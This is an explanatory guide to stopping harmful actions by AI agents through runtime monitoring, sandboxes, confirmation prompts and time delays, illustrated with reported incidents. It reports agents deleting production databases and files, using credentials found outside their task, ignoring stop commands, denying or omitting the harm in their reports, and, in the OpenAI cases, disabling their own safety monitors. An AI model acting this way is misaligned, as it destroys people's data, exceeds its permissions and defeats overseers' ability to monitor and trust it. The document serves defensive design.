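# Stopping harmful actions by AI agents: real-time monitoring, sandboxes, human confirmation and time delays

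## How an AI agent acts, and where a control can stand

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, not only by producing text. A coding agent runs shell commands and edits files, a personal assistant sends and deletes mail, and a wallet agent signs cryptocurrency transfers. Each request to a tool is known as a tool call. Most tool calls are harmless, but in July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database of real records belonging to the business community SaaStr. This happened during a code freeze, after the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Reports of such incidents are becoming more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists 63 incidents first reported in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. These counts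 include researchers' demonstrations and developers' own tests as well as cases of real harm.

Organisations that deploy agents guard against such actions in two ways. Runtime monitoring means watching an agent's actions as they happen and raising an alarm or stopping the agent, without holding each action back. A pre-execution control limits, checks or holds an action before it takes effect. The value of either depends largely on the stage of a tool call at which it operates.

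### One tool call, from request to response

The Replit deletion illustrates how a destructive command can look routine. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search function, and the agent edits the code and then runs the project's tests with `make test`, as most programmers would. The project's documentation mentions that the tests share a database with the live site. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, which deletes 1,206 live records.

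A model cannot run anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. It outputs a structured text request with the name of a tool and its arguments, the surrounding application carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model, which may then issue another request. Ordinary software therefore always sits between the request and the action, and its owner can put a check there. However, some tools, including web search and code execution, run on the model developer's own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of it. The customer can leave such a tool switched off but can rarely stop a particular call.

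Before the call runs, the application may consult a list of rules, run an automatic check or ask a person for permission. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) points out that most agent software executes the call directly, and presents a gateway that holds it until a check returns allow, block or pending. A pending call goes to a human reviewer, and for up to five minutes the agent runs no tools and makes no further model calls. The automatic check adds little delay, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds that a model commonly takes to produce its next output.

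Then the program runs with whatever credentials it holds (keys, passwords or tokens that let their holder act on a system). The harm it does depends heavily on its environment. In the rebuilt Replit case, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When Wang and colleagues ran the same tests against a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the live records intact.

An agent's action may take effect immediately or after a delay. A mail server can hold a message for a minute before sending it. With soft delete, a storage service can hide deleted data for a month before destroying it.

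Monitoring begins only at this point, with a log entry, an alert and a response. The log has to come from the systems the agent touched, because the agent's own account is unreliable. Agents built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of the 136 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined. The agent can't be relied on to raise the alarm either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents damaging files, found that in 68% of reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The developers who took part in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) were also unlikely to catch harm as it happened, because they rarely followed a run live and mostly reviewed the finished work.

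The controls take their places on this path as follows.

| Control | What it does | Where it stands | Does the action wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline check | Decides automatically to allow or block an action | Between request and execution | Yes, for a program |
| Confirmation prompt | Requests a person's approval of a particular action | Between request and execution | Yes, for a person |
| Sandbox | Limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach | Around execution | No, the limits already apply |
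| Enforced delay | Imposes a fixed wait in which someone can cancel | Between request and final effect | Yes, for a set time |
| Runtime monitoring | Raises an alarm or stops the agent | From execution onward | No |

The two families overlap. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents that, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. A faster version could eventually check actions before they happen. It might use the same model to read the same material, but it would be a pre-execution control if each action had to wait for its answer. A vendor's name for a product is therefore a poor guide to which family it belongs to. A buyer should ask whether the action waits for a decision, and what happens to the action if no decision arrives. A sandbox also counts as a pre-execution control, because somebody decided what it would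 allow before the agent made the call.

### Four enforcement points

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building rules into agent software, specifies more exactly where controls sit along an action's path. A Pre-Action Gate evaluates the proposed action before the application dispatches it. An Action-Time Monitor wraps the running tool and can interrupt it midway, for instance when costs pass a limit. A Post-Action Auditor compares the state of the system before and after the action, so it can only prevent the next one. Any of the three can pass a case to an Escalation Router, which brings in a human operator and returns the operator's decision.

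Hard rules, which allow no violation, should be checked at the gate, or at the monitor if the action unfolds gradually. Soft rules, whose violation is undesirable but tolerable, can be checked once partial or complete results exist. Besanson's principle is to use the strongest point available, so a hard rule that can be checked at the gate should never be left to the auditor.

In the `make test` example, the gate acts early enough, but the command doesn't show that the tests write to the live database. A monitor could detect the connection as it opens and might cut it in time. The auditor would see the full effect, the loss of 1,206 records, but only afterwards. Earlier controls tend to have less information about the effect, which is a reason to put some rules in the systems that the agent acts on. If the agent's database account lacks permission to drop live tables, the database will reject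 a command to drop them, however harmless it looks.

Besanson ranks the places to put a rule from weakest to strongest: instructions in the prompt, code around the agent, the tool itself, and systems outside the agent's process. The replications support ranking prompts lowest. Wang and colleagues found that agents caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions on the cases that models had failed most often, and that where a rule already existed, repeating it in the user's message still left harm at 67% to 80%.

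SARC requires an escalated action to be refused if nobody answers, because approval by silence would disable the rule just when reviewers are overloaded. In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more stops at the gate, and a manager has 600 seconds to decide. If the manager changes the order, the new version goes through the gate again. Besanson calls the time limit a "reversibility window", the time in which someone can still undo the action without mounting cost. That description fits when the auditor escalates an action that has already happened, but for an order that nobody has placed yet, the window is just a deadline for the decision.

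SARC is more useful for showing where controls can go than as evidence that they work. In its test, a simulated purchasing task, no hard violation got through as long as the rules were exact, but the setup nearly guarantees that result. Other controls act earlier. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places filters where the agent reads its inputs and checks where it forms a plan, with logging at every stage. Filters and plan checks can make a harmful request by the agent less likely, but another control is still needed to stop any that it makes anyway.

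### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions and gives four reasons why an agent might attempt one. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. One such agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one. The `make test` case is a mistake of this kind. Lastly, a model may pursue a goal of its own.

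Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see that last case in practice. OpenAI has since disclosed two incidents that are hard to classify, which The Korea Times describes in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On October 3, 2026, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat turned off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

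Most of the widely reported harm seems to have more ordinary causes. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and authority that nobody had limited (21). The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an AI Incident Database entry about another data loss, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted PocketOS's production database.

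The proportion differs between counts. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, recorded real harm in 87 failures without an adversary and in 92 attacks. Their count is broader, going back to 2022 and including attacks on AI systems in which no agent acted. They warn against reading their counts as failure rates, since nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident, and the same caution applies to the 62 of 72. Still, preparing only for attackers seems to leave out a large part of the recorded harm. Defences that look for injected instructions won't detect accidents, which involve none. In the replications, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions and in 26% of the sessions without an attacker.

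A control on actions avoids this problem because it works without identifying the motive. The same block can prevent the loss of the table whether the agent was hijacked or careless. Motive does affect how long the block holds, because attackers can adapt to it. Across five models, allowlists, restricted credentials, spending caps and similar checks let harm through in about 4% of sessions. When Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to the check, on a smaller set of cases, the figure was about 28%. Accidents do not adapt, and overeager agents fall somewhere between, since an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to the task may try another route without any ill will.

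### Reversible, recoverable and irreversible effects

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can undo an action's effect. Some actions never reach one. In the 1980s, computer scientists classified database operations by whether and how they could be undone, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the scheme to agents. An action is reversible if a second action can return the world exactly to its earlier state. It is recoverable, or "compensable", if no exact inverse exists but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives an example of each: ticking a box on an unsubmitted form is reversible, sending a mistaken notification is recoverable because a cancellation can follow, and completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

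The notification example is open to dispute. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both views can be right, because a correction helps when the danger is that readers will act on an error, but not when the danger is that they now know a secret. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file does not retract a release.

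Waghmare and Sufi say that exactly restoring an earlier state requires a full record of that state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. The sorting involves a lot of judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the drafts matched the reviewed labels.

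Undoing an agent's action can cause new damage, and many losses can't be fully undone. In the same authors' file tests, restoring a saved copy always erased any later edit by a colleague. Among the file-damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that state whether recovery was possible, 40% describe data that was partly or wholly unrecoverable.

Preparing before an agent acts can keep its action reversible for longer. When Waghmare and Sufi had an agent tool update a small database, the change was final before the tool returned its result, so a later rollback command could not undo it. When they saved the old values beforehand, they could restore the record.

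## Work out whether detection can stop the harm in time

A monitor that lets actions run can prevent harm only if the response time is shorter than the harm time. Harm time runs from the start of an action until stopping it can no longer prevent the harm. Response time runs from the same start until a monitor or a person has stopped the action.

### The timing test

Response time has four parts:

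*response time = time to record + time to detect + time to decide + time to stop*

Recording ends when evidence of the action reaches the system that checks it, which may be much later if logs arrive in batches. Detection ends with an alarm. A person or program then has to decide whether the alarm is genuine and what to do. Stopping ends when the agent's requests no longer have any effect, and includes any time spent looking for the right control. A product's advertised detection speed may cover only one of these parts.

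The cost of a late response depends on the kind of harm. If an agent repeats a small harmful action, such as deleting files one after another, the loss grows with time:

*loss ≈ rate of harm × response time*, up to the total that the agent can reach

Limiting an agent to half as many deletions per minute halves the loss, and so does responding twice as fast. When a single call does all the damage, such as by deleting a whole database, a response helps only if it arrives before the damage becomes irreversible. After that, it prevents nothing, whether it is a second late or a day late.

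The chance of preventing a harm is the chance of detecting the action multiplied by the chance of responding in time once it's detected. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous calls, and the median response takes exactly as long as the harm takes to happen, the team stops about half of the detected calls, or 45% of all dangerous calls. Planning around the median response time is therefore too optimistic. It's safer to plan around a slow but realistic response time, such as that of a team on a Saturday night.

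### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as April 24, 2026. The founder and the cloud provider agree on the deletion but differ on some of the surrounding details.

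The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which Railway's interface accepted without confirmation. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

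Crane says he notified Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied that this should not have been possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

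Four days after the deletion, Railway's developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that one call deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. He disagrees about the backups, saying that the call made them look unavailable to the customer but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, apparently from those copies. He adds that the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours, and that Railway has since extended this delay to the route the agent used.

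The two sides also disagree about who is responsible. Crane blames Railway's design more than the agent, and objects that Railway's tokens gave unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Information Age reports that when people on social media suggested PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered that the agent had found the access by itself.

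Even the length of the recovery depends on when the count starts. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane's statement on the Sunday that Cooper had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, counted from when his team connected with Crane. Yet the recent records had been missing since Friday afternoon, and by Crane's earlier account Cooper had replied to him soon after the deletion. The timing test counts from the agent's call, regardless of when the right person hears of it.

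On that timeline, monitoring had no realistic chance of preventing the deletion. Crane's ten minutes was quick for a person, but the deletion took nine seconds. An automatic monitor might have failed too, because the call took effect immediately and the deletion may have become irreversible as soon as Railway accepted the request. Revoking the token in the third second might not have stopped a request that Railway's system was already carrying out.

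However, the data could still be recovered because a copy survived elsewhere, while the disruption to Saturday's rentals could not be undone. One action can cause several harms that become irreversible at different times, so a team should test separately whether detection can stop each one. Tom's Hardware describes a similar recovery. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a production database with 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots that its owner, a developer named Grigorev, had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped to restore the data within about a day. Both customers depended on their provider to recover data that they could not restore themselves. A company that has not confirmed that such recovery copies exist should plan as if the deletion were final.

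### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, but TechRadar covered it in *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The figures come only from this user's report.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechRadar's coverage, reports that the developer was working on software for analysing historical stock option data. The developer had told the agent to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven recovery tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files. While clearing up, the agent followed these links and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it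 was supposed to delete.

The reported loss averages about 468 live files a second. If the agent deleted them at a steady pace, the damage would have depended on the response time as follows.

| Response time | Live files lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 470 | 1% |
| 30 seconds | about 14,000 | 29% |
| 5 minutes | 48,218 | 100% |

Multiplying the rate by five minutes gives about 140,000 files, but the agent would run out of files after 103 seconds. A response has to come before then to save any files, and each second sooner saves several hundred more.

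The number of files is only a rough measure of the damage. The deletion also reached the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Its index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and history were gone. If the agent deleted the history early, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 live files, but the other 14,000 could not have been restored from Git.

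Detecting the deletion quickly would have been easier than telling whether it was a mistake. At the reported pace, an alarm set to go off after 1,000 deletions would have sounded in about two seconds. But the task legitimately involved deleting thousands of files, so somebody would still have had to work out whether these were the right ones, and that would probably have taken most of the response time. Checking the file paths might not have settled this, because the links could make live files appear to be inside the test copy.

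The agent reported the accident, telling the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. It was more candid than the agents in many of the sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, but it sent the message after the deletion had finished.

### A person who was watching and could not stop the agent

A person supervising an agent closely can detect a harmful action almost immediately, yet the agent may keep running. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, found this out on February 23, 2026, when she connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox.

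Her real inbox was much larger. Agent software condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle, a step called context compaction, and Yue said her instruction was lost in this step. The agent began deleting messages and carried on even though she repeatedly told it to stop. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". The agent was running on that machine, and she ended it there.

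*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), describes only an attempt to delete emails. Both are based on Yue's own report. The explanation that the agent lost her instruction is also uncertain. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence either way.

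Yue had already noticed the problem and knew what she wanted done, so almost all of the remaining response time was spent stopping the agent. Her stop commands, like her original instruction, worked only if the agent obeyed them. A dependable stop works without the agent's cooperation, for instance by ending its process, shutting down its machine or revoking its access to the mail account. It also has to be within reach of the person on duty. A team can measure how long stopping takes by starting a long, harmless task and asking that person to stop it with whatever device they normally carry.

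### How fast intruders move and how fast people respond

An accident happens as fast as the software allows, while attackers have some choice of pace. Recent figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, show both very fast and very slow computer intrusions. The figures cover intrusions in general, most of which may not have involved an AI agent.

In some break-ins, one criminal group gains access to a network and passes it to another, which then does the damage, for example with ransomware. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst used to have most of a working day to follow up the first alert before the hand-off, but 22 seconds is too short to read the alert properly.

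The 22-second figure measures how long one group of attackers takes to hand access to another, and the damage comes later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that the hand-off pattern appeared in only 9% of the investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The time fell partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Still, Mandiant warns that alerts which look minor can very quickly become major compromises, and a team that leaves them until last would struggle to stop these groups.

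Other intruders stay for a long time. The median time to detect an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT worker operations. A response that took a full day could still interrupt many of these intrusions, but only if someone noticed them.

An outage at Railway in May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, shows how long a response can take once an alarm is raised. Google Cloud had suspended Railway's account, which took down much of Railway's service. According to webhosting.today (2026), automated monitoring raised the alarm at 22:10, staff identified the cause at 22:19 and filed an emergency ticket at 22:22, and Google restored access at 22:29. Finding the cause and asking for help took 12 of those 19 minutes. Full service did not return until 07:58 the next morning. This was an outage rather than an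 attack, and nobody had to work out whether the failure was real, so responding to an ambiguous alert about an agent could easily take longer.

AI developers can take similarly long to review their own agents' actions. OpenAI's limit for reviewing its internal coding agents is 30 minutes, which is short enough to find a problem the same day but 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. A harmful call early in a long interaction could go unreviewed for more than 30 minutes, because the limit starts only when the interaction ends.

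Crane's message within ten minutes, Railway's 19-minute repair and OpenAI's 30-minute limit are three examples that measure different things, but all three times are much longer than either deletion took. Even if all three had been five times as fast, the quickest would have taken two minutes, which is still too slow to save either the database or the 48,218 files.

Automating the decision and the stop can cut the response time to seconds or less. But if a program can check an action that quickly and reliably, there is often little reason to let the action run before the check finishes. The automatic check by Yuan and colleagues, for instance, added only milliseconds. Monitoring is more useful when the check takes longer or depends on evidence that exists only after the agent has acted.

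### What monitoring can catch

Some of that evidence appears in the steps that lead up to the harm. Before the agent at PocketOS deleted anything, it had hit a credential error, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. A monitor could treat the use of a credential from outside the task as an alarm in its own right. The response then gets a head start, and the test becomes:

*response time < lead time + harm time*

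Here, the response time starts at the first suspicious step, and the lead time is the time from that step to the harmful call. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab states how long the lead time was at PocketOS. An agent can use a token within seconds of finding it, so an early warning may have helped only if it suspended the agent automatically. In a two-week espionage operation, the lead time may be long enough for people to investigate.

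A monitor can also connect steps that look harmless one at a time. It is normal for a coding agent to read a configuration file or call a cloud provider, so a check that considers only the current call may flag neither. A review of the whole session can show that the request to the provider used a token from the file.

When an agent does harm in many small steps, stopping it late still prevents the remaining harm. Someone who stopped the file deletion after 30 seconds would have saved 71% of the live files. The same applies to an agent that sends a stream of unwanted messages or runs up a bill. Stopping an agent is worthwhile even after a single decisive mistake, because agents sometimes make things worse while trying to repair the first error, as Abdelwahab observes.

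Logs also reveal actions that nobody had written a rule for. SmarterArticles describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks published in October 2026 by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon to test whether agents stay within what their users have authorised. In one of the cases behind it, an agent is allowed to consult a developer forum about a compilation error, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. A rule that allows the forum's address would let this through, and a monitor might find the post only after other people had read it. The owner can still see from the log which rule was missing.

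In the benchmark, agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to prompt such actions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often they happen in ordinary use. Agents overstepped slightly more often when nothing obviously harmful followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). Users have little reason to complain about an overstep that does no visible harm, so regularly reviewing the logs may be the only way to learn of it before a similar action does damage.

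The PocketOS case led to this kind of repair. Crane and Abdelwahab both published the same deletion command, so there was little dispute about what the agent had done. Railway traced the request to an older route that lacked the delay, and changed that route for all its customers. The change came too late to prevent the disruption to PocketOS's weekend, but it should prevent further immediate deletions through that route.

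Monitoring also has the practical advantage of not holding up harmless work. A false alarm from a pre-execution control stops the agent's task, while one from a monitor that only raises alerts takes up the time of whoever investigates it. An organisation can therefore make its monitor more sensitive than its blocking rules and let it use slower, more thorough analysis. People still need to read the alerts, and both the log and the alarm should sit where the agent's credentials can't alter them. The two OpenAI agents that turned off safety monitoring in October 2026 are a good reason to protect the log and alarm in this way.

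### When detection wins

Detection can be enough to prevent a harm when a slow but realistic response would still be faster than the fastest plausible version of the harm. If a deletion can be reversed for 48 hours, there is ample time to undo it even when the response takes a whole night, as long as someone receives the alarm. If a server holds an email for one minute and the sender needs ten minutes to notice a mistake, detection comes too late to stop the email.

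For repeated harm, an organisation can turn the formula round and start from the loss it could accept:

*longest acceptable response time = acceptable loss ÷ rate of harm*

A developer who could tolerate losing 1,000 files would have had about two seconds to stop the agent that was deleting 468 a second. No person can do that reliably. To have ten minutes to respond, the developer would need to limit the agent to about 100 deletions a minute. Limiting the rate may be much easier than responding in two seconds, although it would also slow down legitimate cleanup.

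Monitoring has little chance of stopping a single call that takes effect at once, as Railway's deletion call did in April. Unless an earlier step reveals the danger in time, a faster alarm prevents nothing until the whole response is shorter than the harm time. Cutting the response from 30 minutes to five would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. For such calls, the protection has to be in place before the agent makes the request, or the system that receives the request has to delay its effect.

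## Sort the agent's actions by speed, reversibility and reach

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions a day, and usually only a few could do damage faster than anyone can respond. An organisation can identify those few by making an inventory of every action the agent could take and recording how fast, reversible, far-reaching and frequent each one is. It then assigns a control to each action.

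### List what the agent can do

The list should start from the agent's tools and credentials, because a description of its job will leave out some of the most dangerous actions. At PocketOS, for example, the agent found a token with the broadest of the four levels of access that Abdelwahab describes. So whoever makes the list also has to search the agent's machine for stored credentials and find out what each one permits.

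A single credential can add dozens of entries to the inventory. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an older type of access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. With the broad "repo" permission, this token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Permissions also tend to cover an operation without its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a typical web permission can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. The inventory should then list "transfer any amount to anyone", unless another control sets a limit.

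Actions that widen the agent's own access belong on the list too, because an agent that can create a new access token can in effect add actions to that list. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies permission changes as both irreversible and "risk-amplifying".

### Record four things about each action

Harm time is how long the action would take to cause harm in the fastest plausible case. Reversibility is whether the company could undo the action. Reach is the most one call could affect, such as the number of records or the amount of money. Frequency is how often the agent takes the action in ordinary work.

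Reversibility is easy to misjudge because it can depend on how an action is carried out. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the dashboard's 48-hour recovery window did not cover deletions made through the programming interface. A customer who knew only about the dashboard would have entered 48 hours in the inventory when the right entry was zero. Railway also warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a backup should count towards reversibility only if the agent can't delete it too.

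It is therefore worth testing an undo before relying on it. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

The more often an agent takes a type of action, the more work a control on that action creates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At a company with the same rate, asking a person about every irreversible action would interrupt about one call in 125. A broader rule can interrupt far more often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded benchmark runs without an attack and found that requiring approval for anything the agent could not restore exactly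 would have produced 1,904 requests, or about one for every five calls. The two studies also covered different tasks, so a company should count its own agent's actions before choosing a threshold.

### Ten actions at a small company

Suppose a small software company gives a coding agent a shell, a database account, a hosting account and access to its payment service. An alarm at night may go unanswered for eight hours. Part of the inventory might look like this, though the figures are only illustrative.

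| Action | Harm time | Can the company undo it? | Most that one call can affect | Frequency | Timing test | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | No harm while the contents stay inside | Nothing to undo | One file | Hundreds a day | Passes | Runtime monitoring |
| Read a file containing a password | Under a second | No | Everything the password opens | Rarely | Fails | Sandbox without the file |
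| Edit a file saved in Git | Weeks, while the history survives | Yes, from the history | One file | Hundreds a day | Passes | Runtime monitoring |
| Run the project's tests | Unknown, possibly under a second | Depends on the script | Anything its credentials reach | Dozens a day | Fails | Sandbox with a temporary database |
| Upload a file to the company's private storage | Days | Yes, by deleting it | One file | A few a day | Passes | Inline check of the destination |
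| Publish data or upload it elsewhere | Seconds | No | Everything the agent can read | Monthly | Fails | Confirmation prompt |
| Change records in the live database | Under a second | Partly, if the old values survive | Every record | Weekly | Fails | Inline check, after saving the old values |
| Delete a storage volume | Under a second, or 48 hours with soft delete | Only with soft delete | A whole database | Yearly | Fails without soft delete | Enforced delay |
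| Create an access token | Seconds | Partly, by revoking it | Everything the token opens | Rarely | Fails | Credential without this permission |
| Pay an invoice | Minutes to hours | Rarely, once the money has moved | The account balance | Weekly | Fails | Confirmation prompt and spending cap |

Seven of the ten rows fail if the hosting provider deletes volumes immediately, and each of those needs a control that acts before the harm is final. How often the agent takes an action then narrows the choice of control. The agent runs the tests dozens of times a day, so a person asked to approve each run would probably soon stop reading the requests, and a sandbox is more practical. It pays an invoice only once a week, so a person has time to check each one.

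Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default for each of their classes. The agent may act freely if an action has no effect, and act and then notify someone if the earlier state can be restored. If someone could compensate for the action, the agent should ask or stay within an approved budget. It should ask every time if recovery is hard, and never act alone if the effect is irreversible. These defaults are a reasonable starting point, but reversibility doesn't measure severity. A company can correct a wrong price in its database within minutes and still have to honour several thousand orders, so reach needs its own column.

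### Why an action's name is a poor guide

Sorting tools by name, allowing anything called "read" and blocking anything called "delete", would be quicker but unreliable, because names and descriptions can be wrong. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives each tool a name and a description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. It found that 9.93% did not match, and about a quarter of the mismatches were mainly undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting a PDF file locally, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order directly.

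Developers can also label an MCP tool as read-only or destructive. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains that these labels are only hints, because nothing prevents a tool labelled read-only from deleting files.

Even an accurate tool name omits details of the call that affect its risk. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) puts the same deletion tool in different risk tiers depending on whether a filter limits what it deletes. Uploading a customer list is routine if it goes to the company's own storage but a leak if it goes to a stranger's server, so the inventory can list the two destinations in separate rows.

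No fixed list can sort every action, because the risk of some actions depends on the task. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a command to delete user 7731, which is harmful if it goes beyond what the user authorised. Nobody can tell that from the command's text. An action's name is even less informative when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

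### What 290 reports show about hidden effects

Scripts are particularly hard to sort, because the command shows only which script will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the most detailed evidence. It collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were issues posted on GitHub, and the others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

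The reports consisted of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. Among the incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. A company that guarded only against deletion would therefore miss overwriting, the most common kind of damage, which includes an agent replacing working code with placeholder text. In 42% of cases the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on, so the project's size is a poor estimate of an action's reach.

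Hidden effects contributed to many of the 290 reports. In 52, a filter judged a command by its text, which is unreliable because different commands can have the same effect and one command can have many effects. In 31, a request for approval gave the user too little information about what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

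The researchers concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files, and built a filesystem that records the changes and can undo them. The percentages cover only problems that people chose to post, so they can't show how often agents damage files. But they support the cautious rule that a script's row in the inventory should assume the worst effect that its files and credentials allow.

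### Sorting tools with a language model

An agent may have hundreds of tools, so developers may want a language model to sort them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works. Three people independently labelled 120 tools by consequence, such as deleting, sending or spending. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. He used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

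The model's labels matched the human labels on the main action for 90% of these tools, and on the complete set of actions for 69%. Across all 120 tools, searching for words such as "delete" got the main action right 78% of the time.

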